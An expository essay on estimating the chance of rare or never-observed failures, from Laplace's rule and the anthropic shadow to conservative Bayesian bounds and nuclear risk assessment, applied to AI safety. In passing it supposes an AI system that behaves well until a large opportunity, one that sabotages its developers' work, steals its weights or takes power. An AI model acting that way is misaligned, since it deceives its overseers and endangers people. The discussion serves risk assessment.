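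Littlewood and Strigini considered how much a good development method could add to confidence in a system. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has trained ten safe models would therefore have an 11 in 12 chance that the eleventh is safe, and a more than 8% chance that it is not. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh project is like the others, and in 1993 nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects were.

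Repairs also change the system. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military command system in which engineers corrected each fault as they found it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures tend to appear early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can only become confident that it hasn't by running the program for a long time again. Retraining an AI model after an incident raises the same difficulty, because it may change behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

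Discarding the old record after every change would be too strict. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence from before a software change to the changed system. One relies on the assumption that the change was an improvement. Another combines the earlier record with the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps when little data has been collected since the change. The paper also describes a separate approach, in which developers expand use in stages to keep the risk low while they gather evidence of safe operation. Staged release suits AI systems whose failures are frequent and recoverable. It helps less if a failure becomes possible only at the last stage, because the earlier stages do not test for it.

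An assessor can include this doubt in the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption is true and, to be cautious, supposing that the system will fail whenever it is false. If an assessor is 99% sure that conditions haven't changed in any important way, the cautious estimate of the probability of failure is at least 1%, however many trials there have been without failure. That is often far too pessimistic, but anyone who wants a lower figure has to explain what would happen if conditions had changed.

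### Using structure instead of bare counts

People sometimes know enough about how an event would happen to estimate its probability much better than by counting past cases. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, calculated the probability that one person's vote would decide a US presidential election. Gelman (2005), in a later piece with the same title, explained that there had been only about 50 elections, too few to measure the probability directly, and that other researchers had relied on purely theoretical models. With 50 elections and no decisive vote, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, which is far too high.

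Gelman and colleagues split the event of one vote deciding a presidential election into two parts. The voter's state must be tied without that vote, or one vote short of a tie, and the state must decide the national result. Past elections contain information about both parts, even though they have never occurred together.

One of their rough checks estimates the chance that a single vote decides a presidential election, using a state with 2 million voters and 10 votes in the electoral college, the body that formally elects the president. In 18% of past state results, the Democratic share was between 48% and 52%, a range that covers 80,000 possible vote totals. If these totals are about equally likely, the probability of an exact tie is 0.18/80,000, or about 1 in 444,000. Two of 11 presidential elections were close enough for a switch of 50 electoral votes to change the winner, so a state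 with 10 would be decisive about a fifth as often, or 3.6% of the time. They halved this figure because adding one vote has half the effect of switching a vote from one party to the other. Multiplying the tie probability by the halved figure gives about 1 in 25 million.

In a full forecasting model, the chance that one vote would decide a US presidential election was about 1 in 10 million in close elections such as 1992, and one in hundreds of millions in landslides. Theoretical models that treated votes as coin tosses did not show this difference because they ignored how close the election was expected to be.

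The method works because exact ties arise in the same way as near-ties. Of 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 585 had margins below 1,000 votes, 293 below 500, 49 below 100 and 6 below 10. The count falls roughly in proportion to the margin, and voters don't behave differently as the margin approaches zero. AI incidents may not follow such a regular pattern. A coding assistant's more serious errors could be rarer than its minor ones, in a pattern that researchers could extrapolate. But a system that deliberately avoided small offences while waiting for a large opportunity would not fit that pattern, and its record would look better than average until it acted.

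A clean record can also be more alarming when you look at the separate conditions that must combine to cause a failure. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropically blind*, a commenter imagines tossing a set of coins and dying if they all land on 1. At the start, you don't know whether each coin can land on 1. Suppose there are two coins and you survive ten rounds, during which each coin lands on 1 at least once. Laplace's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance of dying in the next round. But you now know that both coins can land on 1, so if they are fair, the chance is 1 in 4.

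### When failure would remove the observers

The commenter offered the coins as an example of an *anthropic shadow*, although the calculation is ordinary inference from the coins' past results. The term comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argued that people underestimate dangers that could have prevented them from existing. Anyone who looks for a past human extinction will find none, whether extinctions are common or rare.

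The simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues is a giant volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening during some past period and a 10% chance of leaving human survivors if it does. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with people left to study the geological record, 50, or 1 in 11, had an eruption. The true probability is 5.5 times as high as this share. For an event that nobody could survive, the share is always zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should then have no confidence in the historical record.

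Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence that would avoid the problem. For some disasters they could use other planets, since people on Earth would still be here to notice if Mars had collapsed into a black hole. They could not do this for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it before it killed them.

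Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how often catastrophes such as vacuum decay could occur. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and it would be surprising to find ourselves on one that formed so late. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years, with 99.9% confidence.

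Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the Earth's formation date is informative only if a catastrophe would also stop planets from forming later. If the danger begins only once a planet has formed, as with asteroid impacts, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so we can't use the formation date to estimate the danger. The objection rules out the method for most disasters, but much less clearly for vacuum decay, which would leave no place for new planets to form.

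Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our survival does not bias estimates of how often deadly events occur. Our survival is evidence that such events are rare, and the calculation behind the factor of 5.5 leaves this evidence out. Survivors do find fewer eruptions in their record than the true rate would suggest, but a high rate would also have made their survival less likely, and the two effects cancel.

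A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose people have survived for eleven generations, with one eruption in that time, and each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. The true rate is either one eruption every two generations or one every eleven. The chance of surviving all eleven generations is 0.14% at the high rate and 39% at the low one, so survival favours the low rate by 281 to 1. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as common at the high rate. Together, the evidence favours the low rate by 72 to 1. If a coin's chance of landing heads were one of the same two rates, one head in eleven tosses would also favour the low rate by 72 to 1, even though the tosses don't affect anyone's survival.

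Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her. She learns the history of Earth's eruptions and estimates their rate in the ordinary way. Jack knows the same history, and the only other thing he knows is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason for this to make Jack's estimate different from Jill's.

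The remaining dispute is about what Jack should treat as already known. If he takes it for granted that he would exist as an observer of Earth's history, he can't learn anything from Earth's survival. Thomas thinks Jack should start by matching his beliefs to the known chances, as people do with ordinary coin tosses, but admits that philosophers disagree about this starting point. Thomas's position seems stronger, because the alternative requires two people with the same information about Earth to disagree about its volcanoes. His position is also reassuring about vacuum decay, because counting the universe's whole 13.7 billion years of survival gives a tighter limit on the risk than Tegmark and Bostrom's method.

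### Which AI failures a shadow could cover

Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it applies only to failures that would leave nobody to examine the record, which means human extinction or something very close to it. People would know if an AI system had stolen its own weights, shut down a power grid or killed a million people. They would probably also know if AI systems had permanently taken power from humans while leaving them alive.

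Ćirković and colleagues focused mainly on natural hazards, whose rates scientists estimate from millions of years of geological evidence. They noted that this evidence generally reveals little about dangers that people create. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise said that their limit does not generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible.

For AI, the dispute changes very little in practice, because the record is short. If systems capable of causing human extinction had existed for four years, humanity would have had a 66% chance of surviving that period at a 10% annual risk of extinction from AI, and a 99.6% chance at a 0.1% annual risk. On Thomas's view, survival would multiply the odds of the higher risk relative to the lower one by about 0.66, which is weak evidence of safety. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would leave the odds unchanged. If no system has yet been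 capable of causing extinction, the odds stay the same on both views, because there have been no trials.

Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical concern. Thomas describes a researcher who recruits ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If he had chosen them at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, the result would have been impressive. A survey that finds no serious failures among the AI models now in service has the same flaw if companies have already withdrawn the models that failed. The remedy is to list models when they are released and follow them all, including those that companies later withdraw.

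## Measuring how far a conclusion depends on the prior

An assessor who cannot justify choosing one prior over others can still use *prior-sensitivity analysis* to find out how much the choice matters. The assessor lists the priors that a reasonable person could defend, updates each on the same evidence, and reports the lowest and highest results.

Suppose the defensible priors for a hidden flaw in an AI model run from 0.1% to 10%, and a company will release the model only if the probability of a flaw is below 2%. If the model passes a test that catches 90% of flawed models, the posteriors run from 0.01% to 1.1%, so the company would release the model whichever prior it used. If the test catches only 5% of flawed models, the posteriors after a pass run from 0.095% to 9.5%, and the decision depends on which prior the company uses.

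This kind of measurement is part of *robust Bayesian analysis*, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) quotes a demanding version of Berger's position, in which an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and statistical model would lead to roughly the same answer. By that standard, the weak test has not yet produced a good answer about the flaw.

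### Choosing the set of priors

The result depends heavily on which priors count as reasonable. Pericchi (1998) reports in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* that Berger wanted a set that is easy to describe and compute with, and large enough to reflect the assessor's real uncertainty. These aims conflict. For example, a set containing every possible prior is easy to describe but usually gives a posterior range from 0 to 1.

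A common compromise starts with the assessor's best attempt at a prior and admits that it may be partly wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied sets of the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior

where ε is the share of the base prior that the assessor thinks could be mistaken. If ε is 1%, the assessor keeps 99% of the original belief and lets the last 1% go wherever it would change the answer most.

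The two assessors described earlier had beta priors with the same average failure rate, 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the cautious assessor's average was 1 in 2,000 and the confident assessor's was about 1 in a million.

Suppose each assessor has a 1% doubt about their prior. That doubt raises the estimates most if the 1% is placed on a failure rate of roughly 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to matter and low enough that the trials have a fair chance of showing no failures. The cautious assessor's estimate then rises by only about 1%, while the confident assessor's rises almost fivefold, to 4.7 in a million. The confident estimate was low because the original prior gave almost no weight to failure rates that 1,000 trials would often miss, so even a very small doubt about that prior changes the estimate.

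Berger and Berliner also considered narrower sets of priors, in which the stray 1% is symmetric with a single peak, or the combined prior has a single peak. These sets exclude some of the strangest priors, but the assessor has to defend the restriction.

### Finding the worst case

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only those features of a prior that the evidence supports, then finds the worst posterior compatible with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, which applies it to software whose failure could kill people.

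Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, explain why experts can't be expected to give a complete prior. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But an expert on critical software has seen few products and rarely learns the true failure rate of a good one. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore ask for only one number, the probability θ that the software has no dangerous faults and so will never fail.

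Suppose the software then handles n demands without failing, a demand being an occasion on which it has to act. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on one failure rate q. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − θ) q (1 − q)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n)

The numerator is the probability that the software is faulty, survives n demands and fails on the next. The denominator is the probability of the clean record, which a faultless program is certain to produce. To find the worst case, the assessor chooses the value of q that gives the largest result. The result is small when q is very high, because the faulty software would almost certainly have failed already, and when q is very low, because it will rarely fail. The worst value lies in between, close to 1/n when θ is high.

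| Prior confidence θ that the system never fails | Worst-case failure rate q if it is faulty | Chance that it is faulty, after 1,000 clean demands | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 997 | 0.4% | 3.7 in a million |
| 90% | 1 in 963 | 3.8% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 783 | 22% | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 477 | 52% | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 0% | as close to 1 as you like | 100% | no useful limit |

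The evidence is the same in every row, but the worst case is about 300 times higher at 10% confidence than at 99%. At 10%, it is close to the 1 in 1,002 that Laplace's uniform prior gives.

The last row comes from a prior that puts all its probability on a 99% failure rate. An assessor who rules nothing out has to allow this prior, even though a system that fails that often could hardly have passed 1,000 demands. Bayes' theorem moves probability between the possibilities in a prior, and this prior has only one, so the record cannot change it. An assessor therefore can't get a guarantee from a long record without defending at least some belief about the system.

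The guarantee also weakens over longer periods. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine a fleet of cars whose safety system has run for a year without failing. In the worst case, the chance of another year without failure is above 80% if θ was 50%, and above 95% if θ was 90%. Over an unlimited future, the worst-case chance of never failing falls back to θ, because a faulty system could have a failure rate too low to have shown up so far. This is a severe limit for anyone worried that an AI system will ever cause a catastrophe, because no clean record, however long, can raise the lifetime guarantee above the assessor's initial confidence.

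### Where the starting confidence comes from

The assessor must base θ on evidence other than the clean record, because the formula already includes that record. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, think that a θ above 90% can be plausible for a program that only compares a sensor reading with a threshold, if engineers have checked it very thoroughly. It can also be plausible for a narrower claim, such as that a program will never deadlock, if someone has formally proved the claim. They would not believe such a high figure for a word processor or a large telephone exchange.

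Confidence that a system contains no dangerous faults is very useful when the system has a long working life. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. If the system's failure rate is one in a billion per trip, the chance that it never fails in any car during those ten years is only 5%. If there is instead a 90% chance that the system contains no dangerous faults, the chance of no failure is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make.

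A formal proof can fail to match the real machine or its users' actual requirements. A company's record with similar products is also hard to interpret, because nobody can be sure that the earlier products had no faults. To address this, Strigini and Povyakalo assume only that a well-tested past product has a failure rate close to zero, which is a weaker claim than having no faults, and use that in the calculation.

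Bertolino and Strigini add that testing remains useful even when θ is high, because θ doesn't measure how bad a faulty system would be. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

A high θ is much harder to defend for AI. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* treats driving software as certain to have some faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. Developers of a large language model could make a narrower claim, such as that the model has no tendency to sabotage their work. But they have no proof of this comparable to a proof about deadlock, and their past models are informative only if the new one resembles them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) face a similar problem with self-driving cars. Road testing alone would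 take too many miles to be feasible, so they try to make use of what engineers know about a design before it reaches the road.

### What failures and correlated tests change

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve a more general version of the problem, in which the assessor divides the possible failure rates into bands and gives a probability for each. They use their solution to measure how much is lost by leaving a prior incomplete.

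With Laplace's uniform prior, software has to handle 4,602 demands without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then keep only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, or higher still. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the software has to handle 46,861 demands without failure. About nine-tenths of that longer test is needed only because the assessor no longer assumes the other details of the uniform prior. Dividing the failure rate into finer bands brings the worst-case number closer to 4,602.

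A single failure can have a much larger effect. If the assessor has defended only θ, one failure proves that the software is not faultless and removes the only belief that supported the guarantee. The worst-case chance that the software handles future demands then drops to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. To avoid this, the assessor also needs to defend some probability that the failure rate lies in a range that excludes both zero and one, such as one in a million to one in 10,000.

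Salako and Muhammad argue that a result of zero is not too pessimistic, because the evidence and the stated beliefs do not rule it out. They are right about what the assessor has justified, but the zero is not an estimate of how the software will behave, because nobody actually holds the prior that produces it.

Even when a system passes every test, doubt about whether the results are independent can put a low ceiling on confidence. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a reactor's shutdown system has no faults, and gives a 10% chance that its test results are positively correlated, which could happen if all the test cases are too easy or if the procedure that checks the results misses failures. In the worst case, as passing results accumulate, two explanations remain, that the system has no faults or that the tests would have passed anyway. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly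 Correlated Tests* gives a formula for the ceiling on confidence that the failure rate is acceptable. Here it is about 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. If the assessor gives correlation a 30% chance, the ceiling is 70%, so the tests add practically nothing.

Some failures can help in this situation. Once a few runs have failed and many have passed, the assessor knows that the results are not completely dependent on one another, so later passes are stronger evidence. In the paper's self-driving example, confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of miles required. This works only because the assessor had already defended a belief that the cars were very reliable but imperfect. Even with that belief, confidence stays at zero however far the cars drive if the assessor's doubts about independence are too strong.

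### Conservative or candid

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against deliberate pessimism using the example of one of its authors, whose newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. About 13,000 babies had already taken the experimental test, all with correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, and the test detects almost every case.

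Casey's parents needed to know how likely it was that Casey had the disorder, which depended on how often the test gave false alarms. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the test would give about 58 false alarms for each real case, and Casey's chance of having the disorder would be less than 2%. A prior based on knowledge of the test and information from medical experts instead gave an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, or about 18 false alarms for each real case, and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder.

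The figure that was meant to be cautious made the danger to the child look about a third as large. It guarded against overrating the test, but the parents were deciding what to do about a possible illness. A company could make the same mistake with a monitor that watches an AI system for sabotage. If the company overstates the monitor's false-alarm rate to be safe, each alarm will look less serious than it is.

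The paper also shows that an assessor can't avoid the issue by choosing a prior meant to express no opinion. Its example is a new dye for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Priors that statisticians commonly call uninformative give upper limits on the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. The older dye caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that experience gives an average risk of 0.022% for the new one.

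Strigini and Povyakalo could accept the lesson about Casey, because their method lets the inputs vary and looks for the worst value of the final answer. They similarly warn that a prior that looks pessimistic before a test can be optimistic after it. Suppose θ is 50% and the assessor assumes that any faulty system fails half the time. The chance of failure on the first demand is 25%, which sounds cautious. After 20 clean demands, the assessor would put the chance of failure on the next one below one in a million, but the worst case is still more than 1%. An assessor therefore has to repeat the search for the worst case for each new question and each new set of results.

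Honest assessors of an advanced AI model may choose priors that differ a hundredfold. Reporting the range of priors is more informative than reporting only one, which would hide this disagreement. But acting on the most alarming prior isn't necessarily safe, because a false alarm can also do harm.

### Probabilities given as ranges

Some statisticians treat the range as a person's state of belief. In *interval probability*, an event has a lower and an upper probability. Someone who gives a catastrophe a lower probability of 10% and an upper probability of 40% would buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens for up to 10 cents, and would sell it for 40 cents or more. Between those prices, they would neither buy nor sell. Pericchi cites a proof by the statistician Peter Walley that behaviour can be coherent without exact probabilities.

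An ordinary sensitivity analysis uses what Pericchi calls "a class of reasonable priors", meaning that each prior must be one that a sensible person could hold. Interval probability uses what he calls "a reasonable class of priors", where only the class as a whole has to be sensible. Conservative Bayesian inference resembles interval probability in this respect, since it uses priors that nobody would defend individually, but it normally reports only the worst end of the range.

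Lohn proposes reporting the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately, using a related method called Dempster-Shafer theory. An expert gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, which equals C. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't, which equals C + I. Lohn converts these numbers into an ordinary probability by ignoring I and calculating C/(C + N).

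| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

Both experts in the table would report a probability of 25%. The first has complete information and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but possible. The second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available is three to one against a catastrophe. A government might respond to the first by reducing the risk directly and to the second by paying for research.

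The last column shows that even this agreement depends on an assumption. Lohn's formula divides the unknown part in the same proportions as the known part. If the expert instead divided it evenly, the two probabilities would be 25% and 49.9%. The method usefully separates missing evidence from evidence against a catastrophe, but converting the result into a single probability reintroduces a prior.

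Lohn also shows that two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe but report probabilities that differ 250-fold. Sceptics who assign 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 to safety and 0.5 to the unknown would report 0.1%, while worried experts who assign 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 would report 25%. They would disagree about how strong the evidence of safety is and how much remains unknown. Lohn does not know whether real experts think this way, because the surveys he discusses asked them only for probabilities.

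The result also depends on how experts' judgments are combined. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If all their remaining uncertainty is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to safety, one standard method, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2% for both figures. Another, Yager's rule, counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability when experts disagree.

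### Ranges that are too wide, and evidence that widens them

The usual complaint about ranges is that they are too wide to help anyone decide. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) concedes that some conservative results are excessive and proposes ways to narrow them. Zhao also suggests that other conservative results could be used to warn regulators about claims based on looser reasoning. A wide range at least shows that a precise figure came from the prior, though a regulator would still have to decide what to do.

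New evidence can even make a range wider. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that an AI system's failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 tasks, and allows the other 1% of belief to be spread over failure rates in any way. Before testing, the probability that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000 ranges from 0 to 1%. If the system then completes 100 tasks without failing, the top of the range falls slightly, to 0.9%. If it fails once in the 100 tasks, the range becomes 0 to 27%, and if it fails twice, 0 to 98%.

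Two failures in 100 tasks are very improbable at the rate the assessor expected, so they largely discredit the 99% of the prior that the assessor specified. Most of the remaining weight then rests on the 1% that could be anything. Pericchi notes that sets of priors built around a base prior generally become less precise when the data conflict with it. This loss of precision seems a reasonable response to surprising data, and a single precise prior would not have shown it. But it means an assessor can't promise that more testing will narrow the range.

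Owhadi and Scovel (2015) object more broadly, in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, that slight changes to the assumptions can produce very different answers when an analyst looks for the worst prior after seeing the data. Strictly limiting how much the probability of the data may vary between the allowed possibilities makes the answers stable, but then the analyst can't learn anything from the data. Loosening the limit makes learning possible but makes the answers fragile again. Their argument is a strong reason not to search a very large set of priors and treat the extremes as a finding. It has less force when there is independent support for a few firm restrictions, as there can be for θ in a simple shutdown system.

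An assessor can also run the calculation backwards, choosing an acceptable result and working out which prior it requires. With 1,000 clean demands, a worst-case failure probability of 1 in 100,000 requires a θ of about 97%, and 1 in a million requires about 99.7%. If a company wants to claim 1 in a million, the assessor can then ask for its evidence, apart from those 1,000 demands, that the system has a 99.7% chance of never failing.

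## Nuclear practice: accident models, precursors and close calls

An assessor can sometimes support a low prior by examining how the system works. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers estimated the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, although no commercial reactor of the type they were studying had had one. They used *probabilistic risk assessment*, which models the chains of smaller events that would lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each link. Several reactor cores have melted since then, so the estimates can be compared with what happened.

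### One accident and two safety systems

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system works or fails. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once every ten years on average. Two backup cooling systems should then start, and either one can keep the fuel cool. Each fails to start 1 time in 100. The fuel melts only on the branch where both fail. If the failures are independent, that happens in 1 of 10,000 power losses, or once every 100,000 years on average.

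Suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the building they share or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Each system still fails 1 time in 100, so testing either one would give the same results as before. But the shared cause disables both systems in 1 of 1,000 power losses, and a melt now happens about every 9,300 years, almost 11 times as often.

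| Share of failures with a common cause | Average time between melts, two systems | Average time between melts, three systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 10 million years |
| 1% | 50,000 years | 99,000 years |
| 10% | 9,300 years | 10,000 years |

If failures are independent, adding a third system makes the reactor 100 times safer, but if a tenth of failures have a shared cause that disables every system, it reduces the risk by only about 7%. The meltdown frequency then depends almost entirely on how often the shared cause occurs, which is the number engineers have the least data on.

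A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its possible causes, which it joins with "and" or "or". Suppose a cooling system fails if its pump breaks (0.6%) or its battery is flat (0.4%), which gives the 1% used above. An engineer who draws the trees for both systems may notice that they use the same battery. A flat battery would then disable both, and a melt would happen about once every 2,500 years. Fault trees are good at exposing this kind of weakness, but only if someone thinks to include the shared cause.

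### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large application to reactors was the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Operating experience could not have supported a figure as low as 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, so that figure depended on the model. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counted about 300 reactor-years of operation by the largest commercial reactors, with no meltdowns. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 per reactor-year. Adding 2,000 reactor-years from the navy, whose reactors may not be comparable, would lower the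 limit to about 1 in 770.

The NRC had asked Lewis's group to review the study after a long public argument about it. The group thought the logic of event and fault trees was sound but was certain that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because the study had probably underestimated shared causes of failure but had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had done during a fire.

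The group also saw no way to prove that a set of trees included every important accident. It was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had concluded. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience. An assessor of AI faces the same difficulty when a very low risk estimate has to rest on a long argument instead of a long record.

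The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff to use the method with caution, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by Thomas Wellock. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve stuck open. Operators made mistakes, and part of the core melted.

The accident revived the method because WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this finding. WASH-1400 was less accurate about frequencies. At a 1982 briefing recorded in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report*, the official Robert Bernero said that small leaks had turned out to be about ten times as common as WASH-1400 assumed.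 Its analysts had so little reactor data that they based pipe failure rates on comparisons with oil refineries.

One accident was also fairly strong evidence against the study's figure of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. US plants had run for 400 to 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one melt in 450 reactor-years is about 2.2% at the study's rate and about 20% at ten times that rate. Someone who had put 90% on the study's rate and 10% on the higher one should have considered them about equally likely after the accident.

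In *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1991), a study of five US plants, the NRC tried to address the criticism of the error bounds. Where data were missing, its analysts asked panels of specialists for probability distributions instead of single numbers, and carried the spread of those answers through to the final results. Using panels made the judgments visible but also made the results depend on how well experts can judge such probabilities. Rasmussen pointed out that the study's core-melt estimates were close to those of WASH-1400. This agreement is only modest support for either study, since both used the same kind of trees and could have left out the same accidents.

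### Predictions and the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400's rate implies about one core melt over that time. Five reactors have had major core melts, in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

| What is counted | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
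|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors, worldwide | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, worldwide | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Melted reactors, United States only | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

The first row is a weaker refutation than it looks, because its last column assumes that the five melts were independent. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the emergency power of three running reactors. Counting accidents instead of reactors allows for this kind of site-wide shared cause, but someone who lives near a plant with several reactors has good reason to care about all of them.

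The world record may also not be a fair test of WASH-1400, which covered American reactors cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that differed from them in important ways, and the study did not model the Japanese coast. Restricting the count to the United States, with roughly 5,000 reactor-years, leaves one melt, compared with the 0.25 the study predicted. That difference is unremarkable, but each restriction weakens the test. A rate four times as high would fit the American record better, and excluding every accident the model did not cover also excludes the evidence that its list of possible accidents was incomplete.

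The nuclear industry's research institute, EPRI, disputed the Lewis group's doubts. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that WASH-1400 could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but was probably quite pessimistic. Worldwide, there have been three times as many accidents as predicted, which is within that margin, and five times as many melted reactors, which is outside it.

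The NRC also required new equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, so the accident rate of the 1970s is a poor guide to today's. These changes are a reason to expect fewer core melts now, but they don't make the earlier prediction correct. Every serious accident leads to changes that make the record before it less relevant, so the comparison gets harder each time.

### Counting accidents that almost happened

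Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC apply the study's methods to precursors, which are events that complete part of the chain leading to a core melt. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979. It gives each event a *conditional core-damage probability*, the chance that the reactor's core would have been badly damaged given what had already gone wrong.

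Suppose inspectors at the two-system reactor above discover that one cooling system had been broken for a month. The chance of losing outside power in that month was 1 in 120, and the other system would have failed 1 time in 100, so the event scores about 1 in 12,000. If the power had failed while the first system was broken, only the second could have prevented a meltdown, and the score would be 1 in 100.

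Analysts can add up the scores and divide by the number of reactor-years over which the events occurred. Ten events of the second kind in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a score of 1/100, would contribute 10 × 1/100 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 per year. The event tree predicts only about two such events in that time, so seeing ten would reveal an error in its inputs long before a melt occurred.

The scores still depend on the model, however. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, a reactor whose first system has failed has an 11% chance of losing the second as well. The same ten events would then contribute about 1 in 920. Precursors replace some of the model's estimates with observations, but the probability of the last step must still come from the model because that step did not happen.

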